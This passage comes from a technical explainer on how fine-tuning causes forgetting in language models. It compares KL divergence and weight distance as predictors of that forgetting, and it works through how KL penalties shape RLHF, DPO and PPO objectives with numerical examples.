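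KL(q||p) = KL(q||filtered) − log p(S).

The second term is the same for every q. The first term is never negative and is zero only when q is the filtered distribution.

Suppose a model gives probability 0.4 to a correct answer A, 0.1 to another correct answer B, and 0.5 to wrong answers. Filtering out the wrong answers gives 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, with a reverse KL of −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats. If the model is instead trained on examples that always give B, and learns them perfectly, it is also correct every time, but the reverse KL is −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats. The extra 1.61 nats come entirely from moving probability from one correct answer to the other. Supervised fine-tuning on another model's responses can easily do this. In the maths task, for instance, the example solutions came from DeepSeek R1, a much larger model with its own style.

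Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward repeats the filtering in small steps, each time starting from the current model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this process converges to the fully correct distribution closest to the starting model, provided that the distributions the model can represent form an exponential family and at least one of them is fully correct. They acknowledge that neural networks generally don't meet the first condition, so the theorem explains a tendency but guarantees nothing about a real language model. The closest fully correct distribution can also be far from the starting model. If the starting model answers correctly once in a thousand attempts, the filtered distribution is 6.9 nats away.

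Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning in that it can push probability away from wrong answers as well as towards right ones. To find out which difference matters, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task. Two of them sample answers from the current model. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, learns from both correct and wrong answers, while a simpler algorithm learns only from correct ones. The other two methods use fixed answers. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning learns only from correct answers, while SimPO contrasts correct answers with wrong ones. At equal accuracy, the two methods that sampled from the current model had moved much less in KL divergence and forgotten less. Learning from wrong answers made little difference.

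In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of one to eight billion weights. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, then tested it on the other two tasks, a maths test and two safety tests. An eight-billion-weight Llama trained on general knowledge by supervised fine-tuning gained 11 percentage points on that task and lost an average of 38.5 on the other tests. With GRPO, it gained 14.6 points and lost nothing on the other tests.

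One of their comparisons complicates the explanation based on the lemma. In "Self-SFT", they sampled five responses per prompt from the reference model and used the correct ones for supervised fine-tuning. These samples come from the filtered distribution that the lemma identifies as the nearest. Yet a one-billion-weight Llama trained this way on general knowledge had a forward KL of 39.3 and lost 34.6 points on other tasks. With GRPO, the forward KL was 4.1 and the loss was 0.3 points.

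The likely reason is that a few samples don't capture the whole distribution they came from. Supervised fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of the stored responses, and the loss is lowest when the model produces only those. Such a model is very far from the reference model. With fresh samples from the current model, the average update shrinks to zero once every response is correct, because the rates of change of all the probabilities add up to zero. This is also why the Fisher approximation has no first-order term. The samples don't have to be completely fresh. When Chen and colleagues generated new responses at the start of each epoch, supervised fine-tuning reached a comparable or higher accuracy on the target task with little or no forgetting.

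They also simulated the process with two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. On-policy learning, which uses the model's own samples, moved the second curve to its target and left the first almost unchanged, while learning from fixed samples took probability away from the first. When the target was further away, on-policy learning began to damage the first curve too, so its advantage depends on the new behaviour being close to what the model already does.

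### Exceptions to the KL rule

Chen and colleagues also tested directly whether KL divergence predicts forgetting. They trained a small Llama and a small Qwen model, each in three ways on three tasks, and found a correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting. A straight line therefore accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting (0.52 squared), compared with 71% for Shenfeld and colleagues' curve.

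Some individual cases look worse for the KL rule than the average does. The small Qwen model had a forward KL of 34.9 after GRPO on Countdown and lost 0.9 points on other tasks. After Self-SFT on general knowledge, its KL was only 3.0, but it lost 14 points. This comparison is a somewhat unfair test of the rule, because the two KL values come from different prompts and responses. The Countdown values run as high as 1,255, which suggests that they are sums over long responses. A rule for predicting forgetting across tasks would have to account for response length, which raw KL divergence doesn't do.

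Comparing the methods on one model and one task at a time is fairer, and gives a mixed result. In all six combinations of model and task, GRPO had the lowest KL divergence and forgot very little, while the two supervised methods forgot a lot. KL divergence did not reliably rank those two, since the one with the larger divergence forgot more in only two of the six combinations. In some of the other four, though, their forgetting differed by only a point or two, and each KL estimate used just 100 examples.

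Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, taught models the contents of documents, either invented news reports that contradict what a model knows or biomedical texts. For two models, they correlated the per-token KL divergence on the training text with the loss of ability in instruction following and maths, and found that the correlation changed sign.

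| Model | Training documents | Correlation with loss in instruction following | Correlation with loss in maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation is calculated from only six trained models. At that sample size, a correlation must be above about 0.81 or below about −0.81 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and none of these is. They therefore don't establish that a larger KL divergence ever goes with less forgetting. But a relation as strong as the one in *RL's Razor* would rarely produce a correlation of −0.55, even with six models. The biomedical documents also caused less forgetting in general, which left less variation to predict. Ordinary fine-tuning on them did not change Llama's instruction following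 at all.

These exceptions count against a universal law in which a given KL divergence on the new task produces a given amount of forgetting. They don't support weight distance as an alternative, because neither Chen and colleagues nor Padmanabhan and colleagues tested it as a predictor. The only direct comparison is still the one on ParityMNIST, where KL divergence predicted forgetting much better than weight distance did.

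### Which restraint prevents forgetting

A good predictor of forgetting would be most useful if penalising it also prevented forgetting. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* directly compares penalties on weight change with penalties on output change. The experiments use simple facts, such as which country a place is in or what language a book is in. The researchers asked Qwen 2.5 1.5B each question 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt, to find out what it already knew. They counted a fact as known if the model was right every time and as unknown if it was never right. The training set contained 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The researchers measured forgetting by the model's accuracy on other known facts that were left out of training.

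With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, held-out accuracy peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model was learning the format of the questions. It then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, held-out accuracy ended at 96%, so the harm came from learning new facts and not from fine-tuning itself.

The output penalty in this comparison goes by the name of self-distillation. The researchers first train the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the format, and freeze a snapshot πs. They then train on the full set with the loss

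loss on the examples + λ × average of KL(πs||π),

where the average runs over the token positions in the training text and λ is 1. This is a forward KL with the snapshot as the reference model. Before the comparison, a temperature of 0.5 sharpens both distributions, which gives likely tokens more influence. (The full formula also multiplies the penalty by the square of the temperature.)

The four alternatives to KL regularisation all act on the weights. They are an L2 penalty on the squared distance from a snapshot of the weights, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), ordinary weight decay, and LoRA, which limits the form of the change instead of its size. The researchers tried several strengths or ranks for most of these and reported the best.

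| Restraint | Accuracy on held-out facts | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.780 | 0.946 |
| Weight decay | 0.804 | 0.909 |
| L2 towards a snapshot | 0.809 | 0.949 |
| EWC | 0.826 | 0.948 |
| LoRA (rank 64) | 0.834 | 0.948 |
| Self-distillation | 0.908 | 0.934 |

Self-distillation recovered about 13 of the 15 lost points and lowered the score on the new facts by about one point. The best weight method recovered about five points. Self-distillation also helped larger models. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B kept about 95% of the held-out facts with it and 85% or 86% without it.

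A strong enough weight penalty can protect old facts. With a much larger coefficient, EWC raised held-out accuracy to 0.869, but the model then learned only 44% of the new facts. EWC was also at a disadvantage because it needs data from the old task to compute the Fisher matrix. Nobody outside the developer has Qwen's pretraining data, so the researchers used a sample of the known facts instead. Most people who fine-tune an open model are in the same position.

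The ranking also depends on the developer wanting the model to learn the new facts. Training only the attention layers kept held-out accuracy at 0.931, higher than self-distillation did, but the model learned just 1% of the new facts. This restriction on weights is the better choice for someone who wants to change a model's format or style without changing its knowledge, and it doesn't require running a second model. With 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses, accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 below with self-distillation and 0.9 below with attention-only training. The test had only 229 questions, so the last two figures are about two questions apart.

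An experiment with invented places helps explain why the weight penalties did poorly. The researchers assigned countries to two kinds of made-up places, some with names recombined from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others with random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on a million facts about the recombined names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on a million facts about the random identifiers, which the model learned just as completely, lowered it by no more than 4. The number of facts also mattered, but mainly when the new names resembled real ones. With 10,000 facts about recombined names, accuracy fell by only about 10 points.

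They account for this with a simple model of memory, in which a matrix W connects a vector k for each subject with a vector u for each answer. The logit for answer y to a question about subject h is uyᵀWkh. One training step on a new subject j with answer a adds

ΔW = η (ua − ū) kjᵀ

to the matrix, where η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The logit of answer y for an old subject h therefore changes by

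η × uyᵀ(ua − ū) × kjᵀkh.

The last factor measures the overlap between the two subjects. If j is Bergadena and h is Milan, the overlap is large, so teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. The overlap is small if j is a random identifier, and the model still places Milan in Italy. But the length of ΔW is η × ‖ua − ū‖ × ‖kj‖, which doesn't involve kh. An L2 penalty is therefore the same for harmful and harmless updates of the same length, whereas a KL penalty depends on how the logits change.

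This leaves a gap in the explanation, because self-distillation computes the penalty on the training text, which doesn't mention Milan. The researchers propose that held-out subjects have internal representations similar to those of the training subjects, so restraining the logits for the training subjects also restrains them for the held-out ones. If so, the protection should be weaker for knowledge that has little in common with the training text, although training should also endanger such knowledge less. The memory model treats the subject vectors as fixed during training, and it predicts which effects are larger, but not by how much. It fits the experiments with names well, but it models only one kind of forgetting.

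### Where a KL penalty helped less

Padmanabhan and colleagues had much less success with an added KL penalty. In their experiments with news reports, ordinary fine-tuning cut the maths score of Qwen 2.5 7B from 49.9% to 24.5%. With a KL penalty the score was 27.6%, and with LoRA it was 43.5%. The penalty helped the smaller Qwen 2.5 3B more. Its maths score fell only from 37.2% to 36.2%, compared with 23.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. For Llama 3.1 8B, the penalty slightly improved the maths score but left instruction following worse than with no penalty.

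With the larger Qwen model, LoRA, which restricts the weights, beat the KL penalty on outputs, but it also learned less, so the result does not necessarily contradict the comparison on simple facts. The LoRA version answered 35.6% of the questions about the news reports correctly, against 40.1% with the KL penalty and 40.9% with no restraint. A later test in the same paper suggests that learning less accounts for much of LoRA's advantage. Ordinary fine-tuning with a lower learning rate scored 45.2% in maths and 36.3% on the news, slightly better than LoRA on both. A fair comparison has to hold constant how much each model learned, as the comparison on simple facts nearly does.

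The penalties also differed. Padmanabhan and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.1 for every model and measured divergence from the original model, not from a snapshot already trained on the task's format. They could not tune every combination, so all methods shared a learning rate chosen for the best news or biomedical score. Their results show how an untuned KL penalty may perform, but are weaker evidence of how well a tuned one could.

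Their own remedy, DiSC, uses the KL divergence to teach the new material. A frozen copy of the model reads the beginning of a document and predicts the next sentence. The model in training has to match these predictions without seeing the beginning, which it can do only by storing the content in its weights. Qwen 2.5 7B trained this way scored 44.2% on the news and 44.3% in maths. It learned more than with ordinary fine-tuning and kept most of its earlier ability. DiSC has something in common with on-policy training because the learning target comes from the model itself, although the text comes from the documents.

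Chen and colleagues tested a KL penalty in reinforcement learning, where it is standard. Models trained with GRPO forgot roughly as little without the penalty as with it, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. This doesn't show that the penalty is useless, because most of these runs had very little forgetting to prevent even without it. But it rules out the penalty as the main reason reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues' results also rule this out, since they found the same advantage with no penalty.

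### Protecting the directions that an ability uses

If weight penalties fail because they ignore which inputs a change affects, a penalty on the weights could be designed to take those inputs into account. Zhou and Xie (2026) use this information in *Fora*, which works on the weights to protect one chosen ability at a time. They run 500 to 1,000 inputs that use the ability, such as sentences to translate, through the model and record the activations, the lists of numbers that enter each layer. They don't need correct answers for these inputs. In each layer, they find the 16 directions along which the activations are largest on average and make them the columns of a matrix Q.

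They then build the weight change so that it cannot respond to those directions. Where ordinary fine-tuning adds a matrix M to the weights, their method adds

P M (I − QQᵀ).

The factor on the right removes the part of an input that lies along the protected directions before M acts on it. Suppose a layer has two inputs and the protected direction is the first. An input of (3, 2) then reaches M as (0, 2), and an input of (3, 0) reaches it as (0, 0), so the new weights have no effect on (3, 0) whatever M contains. Similarly, the factor P stops M from changing the 100 strongest output directions of the original weights. The full method adds a small term that can rescale the weaker directions of the original weights, but this term made almost no difference to the results.

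For the main test, Zhou and Xie first trained Qwen3-1.7B to translate between English and Chinese, then trained it on COGS, a task of turning sentences into logical formulas. They used perplexity to measure how much translation ability the model lost.

| Method | COGS accuracy | Translation perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on COGS | – | 4.35 |
| No restraint | 99.0% | 4.74 |
| L2 towards the starting weights | 98.5% | 4.75 |
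| EWC | 98.8% | 4.77 |
| Output penalty on COGS inputs | 92.1% | 4.39 |
| Fora | 98.7% | 4.39 |

Unrestrained training lowered the model's log-probability on translation by 0.086 nats per token, and Fora lowered it by 0.009. The two weight penalties did not help preserve translation. The output penalty, a form of distillation from the original model, preserved translation as well as Fora did, even though it compared the two models only on COGS inputs. But it lowered accuracy on the new task by seven points, a much larger drop than self-distillation caused in the experiment with simple facts.

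In another version of the method, Zhou and Xie protected the directions in which the original weights are largest, instead of those that translation uses. Perplexity rose to 4.86, worse than with no protection. Because the two versions differ only in which directions they protect, this comparison is the clearest evidence that the useful distinction between restraints is whether they take account of the relevant inputs. A KL penalty does so by comparing outputs on chosen text, and Fora does so by recording activations on chosen text.

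The effects were smaller in the other tests. When the same translation model learned school mathematics, perplexity rose only to 4.40 without any restraint, and was 4.35 with Fora. In the reverse direction, a model trained on school mathematics saw its mathematics score fall from 49.7% to 47.4% as it learned to translate. With Fora the score fell only to 48.8%, but the translation was slightly worse. All of these tests used a single small model with 1,000 training examples per new task. Fora also protects only abilities that someone has identified and collected inputs for. It would not prevent a side effect like the spread of OpenAI's goblins, because nobody would have included goblins among the protected directions.

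### When weight distance is good enough

Despite these results, weight distance is still attractive in practice because measuring it requires no text. Two methods from 2026, ORBIT and RAFT, use it for this reason, as a sign of forgetting that takes little compute.

Under the Fisher approximation, the size of a weight change indicates how much the outputs change only if its direction is also known. Weight distance is therefore a reasonable substitute for measuring output change when several runs move the same model's weights in similar directions. The outputs are then about equally sensitive to each change, so the run that moves the weights furthest also changes the outputs the most. This can happen when a developer trains one model with one recipe and wants to compare checkpoints, or to stop a run before the weights have moved too far.

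Weight distance is less reliable when the weight changes point in different directions, as they probably do when a developer compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, LoRA with full training, or one dataset with another. The ParityMNIST results pooled runs from different training methods, which helps explain why weight distance predicted forgetting so badly there. Shenfeld and colleagues saw large weight changes without forgetting, and forgetting after small ones. They did not publish separate fits for each training method, and weight distance might well have predicted forgetting better within a single method.

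The number format used in training also affects how many weights change. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this explained earlier reports that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights, which had seemed a possible reason for its mild side effects. The cause was bfloat16, a 16-bit format too coarse to record many of the small updates. When they repeated the training in a 32-bit format, performance was identical but many more weights changed.

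Neither weight distance nor the KL divergence that predicted forgetting in *RL's Razor* requires data from the old tasks. The paper measured KL divergence only on prompts from the new task, which a developer already has. Weight distance saves only the compute needed to run both models on those prompts. A developer who has to compare hundreds of checkpoints can measure both distances on a few of them first, then use weight distance for the rest if the two measures rank those few in the same order.

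## How the KL penalty works in a training objective

A developer who wants the KL divergence to restrain training, and not only to measure its effects afterwards, has to put it into the objective, the quantity that the training algorithm raises or lowers by adjusting the weights. In reinforcement learning the algorithm usually maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π(·|x) || π0(·|x)),

where r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, and E is the average over prompts and over the responses that π generates. In supervised fine-tuning the algorithm minimises

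L(π) = −E[log π(y|x)] + β × (KL term),

where E is now the average over the collected examples. The KL term is commonly the forward KL, averaged over token positions. In the reward form, β is a price. If β is 0.1, a change that adds one nat of divergence is worth making only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.1.

The reward form is older than large language models. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied it to a small network that composed melodies. Networks trained only to predict the next note tended to produce wandering, repetitive melodies, so the researchers added rewards for following rules of music theory. Because such rules don't fully capture what makes a melody good, the researchers also penalised divergence from a frozen copy of the trained network. They took the idea from KL control, a branch of control theory in which departures from a default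 behaviour are penalised.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) combined the KL penalty with a reward learned from human judgements to fine-tune GPT-2, a language model with 774 million weights. In one task, people chose the most "positive and happy" continuation of a passage from a book. They judged only style, and the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

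### One training step with a reward

In each training step, the current model π, but not the reference model π0, generates a response to a prompt. A reward model or an answer checker scores the response. The program then runs π and π0 once each over the finished text to get the log-probability that each model assigns to every token in the response.

Suppose the response has three tokens and a score of 1.2, and β is 0.1.

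| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under π | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.7 |
| Log-probability under π0 | −0.4 | −2.5 | −0.4 | −3.3 |
| Log-ratio | 0.2 | 1.5 | −0.1 | 1.6 |

The program multiplies the total log-ratio by β and subtracts the result from the score, which leaves 1.2 − 0.16 = 1.04. Most of the penalty comes from the second token, which is much more probable under π than under π0. The third token slightly reduces the penalty because it is less probable under π than under π0. The log-ratio of a single response is only an estimate of the reverse KL.

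The algorithm then adjusts the weights of π to make responses with a high penalised reward more probable. It treats the log-ratio as a fixed number, like the score, although the log-ratio also depends on the weights. This doesn't change the average update, because the ignored gradient of log π(y) averages to zero, for the same reason as in the Fisher approximation.

Implementations differ in where they apply the penalty. With PPO, the algorithm behind much early RLHF, they usually subtract it from the reward at each token and add the score at the last token. With GRPO, they normally put it directly into the loss, as Lambert explains.

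The reference model needs memory as well as computing time. With LoRA, no second copy is needed, because running the network with the adapter switched off gives π0. This works only if the intended reference is the model underneath the adapter.

### One training step with examples

In the supervised form, the program runs both models over a prompt and its stored response, without sampling new text. At each position it computes the ordinary loss, −log π(stored token), and the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. It adds β times the divergence to the loss and adjusts π to lower the total. The divergence can be computed on the training examples, as in the self-distillation experiment on simple facts, or on a separate set of text that the developer chooses.

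Consider one position with three possible tokens, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The stored response has the third token there. At the start π equals π0, so the divergence is zero and only the ordinary loss, −ln 0.01 or 4.6, has any effect. As training raises the third token's probability, the divergence grows and begins to push back. If the model can set the probabilities at this position freely, the two forces balance where

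π = (q + β × π0) / (1 + β).

Here q is the distribution in the training data, which in this case gives the third token probability 1. With the forward KL, the result is thus a weighted average of q and the reference model's distribution. For β = 1 it is (0.45, 0.045, 0.505), and for β = 0.1 it is (0.08, 0.01, 0.91).

### The best distribution under the reward form

The reward form has an exact solution too, and it is not an average. For a single prompt, both terms of J are averages over responses from π, so we can write them as one sum:

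J(π) = Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π0(y))].

Taking out a factor of −β and writing r(y)/β as the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β) gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / (π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ].

This is almost a KL divergence, except that the numbers π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1. Let Z be their sum, and define

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

These probabilities do add up to 1. Replacing π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) with Z × π*(y) in the logarithm gives

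J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π || π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimal distribution for this objective. It is obtained by multiplying each response's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β), then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. This is often called an exponential tilt.

Suppose the reference model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and multiplying the probabilities by these gives 0.90, 0.245 and 0.074. Dividing each result by their sum, 1.219, gives the second row of this table.

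| | A | B | C | Average reward | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.12 nats |
| β = 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 3.7 nats |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4.6 nats |

With β = 1 the best response is six times as common as before but still rare. With β = 0.25 it dominates.

Z cancels when comparing two responses, so the odds between them change by a factor of exp((r1 − r2)/β), where r1 and r2 are their rewards. Each extra point of reward multiplies the odds by about 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 55 when β is 0.25. Responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the solution approaches the filtered distribution in Shenfeld and colleagues' lemma as β shrinks towards zero. That distribution keeps only the correct answers,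 in their original proportions.

The formula also shows that the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward changes π* in the same way as halving β, while adding a constant to every reward has no effect. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled their reward model so that its scores on the reference model's outputs had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

If π0(y) is zero, then π*(y) is zero whatever the reward, so training with the penalty can only reweight responses that the reference model could already produce. In the supervised form with a forward KL, however, the weighted average gives a response from the training data some probability even if π0 gave it none.

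For real language models this protection is weaker than it sounds, because they give almost every text some probability. If the original model gives a harmful response a probability of one in a billion and a harmless one a probability close to 1, the harmful response needs a reward advantage of β × ln(10^9), or 20.7β, to become equally likely in π*. That is 20.7 points with β = 1 but only 0.41 points with β = 0.02. In practice, though, training would hardly ever sample the harmful response, and so could not reward it.

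Training may not reach this solution. Ziegler and colleagues checked this with a smaller GPT-2, rewarded by a classifier that recognises positive reviews. Since they knew the reward exactly, they could estimate the highest achievable average reward by drawing many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by exp(r/β). After two million training continuations, the fine-tuned model's average reward was still well below this estimate at the same KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. They could not make the comparison at large divergences, where too few of the reference model's samples resemble the target.

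### The reference model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, the probabilities held before seeing some evidence. It multiplies each probability by how well that possibility explains the evidence, then rescales the results to get the posterior. Here the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) represents the evidence, and π* is the posterior.

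In the three-response example, subtracting 2 from every reward leaves π* unchanged and makes the rewards −2, −1 and 0, so exp(r) becomes 0.135, 0.368 and 1. We can read these as the probabilities that a judge approves of A, B and C. Someone who learns only that the judge approved of a response from the reference model should believe that it was A with probability 0.74, B with 0.20 and C with 0.06, as in the row for β = 1. Setting β to 0.25 raises each approval probability to the fourth power, as if four independent judges had all approved, so the same reward counts as stronger evidence when β is smaller.

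This reading also suggests that one can obtain π* without training, by drawing responses from the reference model and keeping each with its probability of approval. Korbak and colleagues note that such filtering, like other methods that change only how a model generates text, targets the same kind of posterior. As β falls, one has to draw many more responses for each one kept. In the example, the filter keeps 16% of the responses with β = 1 but only 1.2% with β = 0.25.

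Without the penalty, the objective has no prior, and the best distribution puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they stress that it doesn't result from a faulty reward. Even if one response really is the best, a developer seldom wants a model that always writes it. A model that keeps a range of responses can express uncertainty, and variety is useful in itself. In experiments, maximising reward alone has led to repetitive and less fluent text in tasks including translation and code generation.

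The penalised reward is r(y) + β log π0(y) − β log π(y). The last term preserves variety by rewarding the model for not putting too much probability on any one response. Jaques and colleagues compared this with a simpler scheme that adds only log π0(y) to the reward. That scheme favours responses that the original model finds probable, but its optimum is still a single response. In the example with β = 1, r + log π0 is −0.11 for A, −1.41 for B and −2.61 for C, so the optimum is to answer A every time.

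Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that RLHF succeeds because it minimises a divergence from a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. They reason that reinforcement learning degenerates without a KL penalty, while methods that minimise such a divergence work well without being reinforcement learning. The mathematics of the optimum supports the first claim, but practice has since weakened it. Lambert lists several reasoning models, including Magistral and Skywork OR-1, whose developers removed the penalty and still got useful models. An answer checker gives the same top reward to every correct solution, so outputs can vary even at the optimum, and training can stop before reaching it. Models trained on-policy also tend to stay near their starting point even without the penalty.

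Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account also does not explain why, in one set of RLHF experiments, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The exponential tilt partly explains this. When β is large, π* gains about V/β in average reward over the reference model, where V is the variance of the reward under π0, and its KL divergence from π0 is about V/(2β²). Eliminating β makes the gain about equal to the square root of 2V × KL. However, this relation describes the optima for different values of β, and a training run need not pass through them.

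### How DPO builds in the penalty

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) turns the formula for π* around. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, of which people preferred one. Taking logarithms in the formula and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π0(y)] + β log Z.

The usual model of preferences, due to Bradley and Terry, assumes that people prefer y1 to y2 with probability σ(r(y1) − r(y2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term β log Z is the same for both and drops out of the difference. That is fortunate, because computing Z would require a sum over all possible responses. Putting the model in training, π, in place of π* gives the loss for a preferred response yw and a rejected response yl:

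−log σ( β log[π(yw)/π0(yw)] − β log[π(yl)/π0(yl)] ).

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method of the same name, which it presents as a way to learn from preferences with a simple classification loss. Each training step runs the model being trained and the reference model on two stored responses and computes four log-probabilities. It uses no reward model, samples no responses and computes no KL divergence. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model. Because the responses are fixed, a developer can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, store them, and remove that model from memory.

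The penalty acts through β in this loss, and a smaller β allows a larger departure from the reference model, as in the reward form. If people prefer one response to another 80% of the time, the loss is lowest when the expression inside σ equals ln 4. With β = 1, the odds of the preferred response relative to the other are then 4 times as high as under the reference model. With β = 0.1, they are 4^10, or about a million, times as high.

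The equivalence has limits because many datasets contain only one judgement per pair, which records the preference as 100%. The loss on each such pair then keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities widens, so no finite departure from the original model minimises it, whatever the value of β. A later variant, Identity Preference Optimization, changes the loss to counter this overfitting.

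The DPO loss depends only on how the preferred response's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. If the preferred response falls from a probability of 0.10 to 0.05 while the rejected one falls from 0.10 to 0.001, the loss improves, although 0.149 of the probability has moved to other responses. Lambert reports that DPO training commonly lowers both probabilities, possibly in favour of behaviour that the data never covered. A KL penalty measured on the model's own samples would include the responses that gained probability. DPO has the same optimum as the penalised objective when the preference data are rich enough to determine the reward, but away from that optimum it doesn't restrain the model in the same way.

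### Fixed coefficients, targets and hard limits

The simplest way to set β is to choose a fixed value. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summarising news articles and 0.03 for summarising Reddit posts. For InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) compared a range of values by asking people to rate the resulting models. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02, while 0 and 2 both gave poor results. This was true even though the training also included some of the original pretraining text, which is another way to keep a model near its starting point.

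A fixed β sets the price of divergence and leaves the amount open. In Ziegler and colleagues' runs, models trained with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β after each batch:

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

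new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e).

If the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 6.6, then e is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 9 nats, e would be 0.5, but the limit reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. Doubling β at that rate takes 35 batches, so the divergence can stay above the target for some time. The targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment, or 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token over continuations of 24 tokens.

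With a hard limit, training would instead maximise the average reward over all distributions whose KL divergence from the original model is at most δ. The solution is again an exponential tilt, with whatever β makes the divergence equal to δ. (A distribution with more reward and no more divergence would have a higher J than π*, which is impossible because π* maximises J.) In the three-response example, a limit of 0.12 nats gives the same distribution as β = 1. A limit of 5 nats has no effect, since a model that always answers C is 4.6 nats from the original.

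A fixed β and a fixed limit on divergence have different effects when the reward changes. If the three rewards are doubled to 0, 2 and 4, the divergence of the best distribution rises from 0.12 to 0.92 nats with β fixed at 1, whereas with a limit of 0.12 nats the best distribution stays the same. A fixed β is the better choice if larger rewards justify a larger departure from the original model. A target or limit is safer if nobody knows how much departure a point of reward justifies. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert describes modern practice as having moved back to a small fixed β, or to no KL term.

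### Why limits on each update don't limit the total

Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and its successor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), also limit how far a model moves, but they measure the distance from a recent version of the model, πold, rather than from the original. Both learn from a batch of responses that πold generated. Those responses are reliable evidence only about models close to πold, so too large an update can make the model worse. TRPO caps the KL divergence between πold and the updated model. PPO uses a simpler method, based on the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, π/πold. If the token contributed to a better result than expected, PPO stops rewarding further increases once the ratio passes 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2. If the result was worse than expected, it stops rewarding decreases below 1 − ε.

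After each batch, the current model becomes the new πold, and the limit on change is measured from there. Suppose a model gives a certain answer with probability 0.01, and each batch raises that probability by the full 20% allowed. After 25 batches the probability is 0.01 × 1.2^25, or about 0.95. Each update has a reverse KL of at most 0.11 nats, but the reverse KL of the final model from the first is 4.2 nats. A penalty relative to π0 would have grown throughout, because π0 stays fixed.

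In 2016, Jaques and colleagues penalised divergence from the frozen pretrained network because they wanted to retain what it had learned from data. Ψ-learning, one of the methods they built on, had instead penalised divergence from the model of the previous iteration.

PPO's limit can also have no effect. At the first update on a batch, π and πold are the same model, so every ratio is 1 and no ratio exceeds the limit. Developers often make only one update per batch when training language models, and Lambert notes that only the KL penalty then restrains the model. The number of updates varies. The developers of Tülu 3 made four per batch for their models with 8 and 70 billion weights but one for the largest, while the DAPO recipe uses 16.

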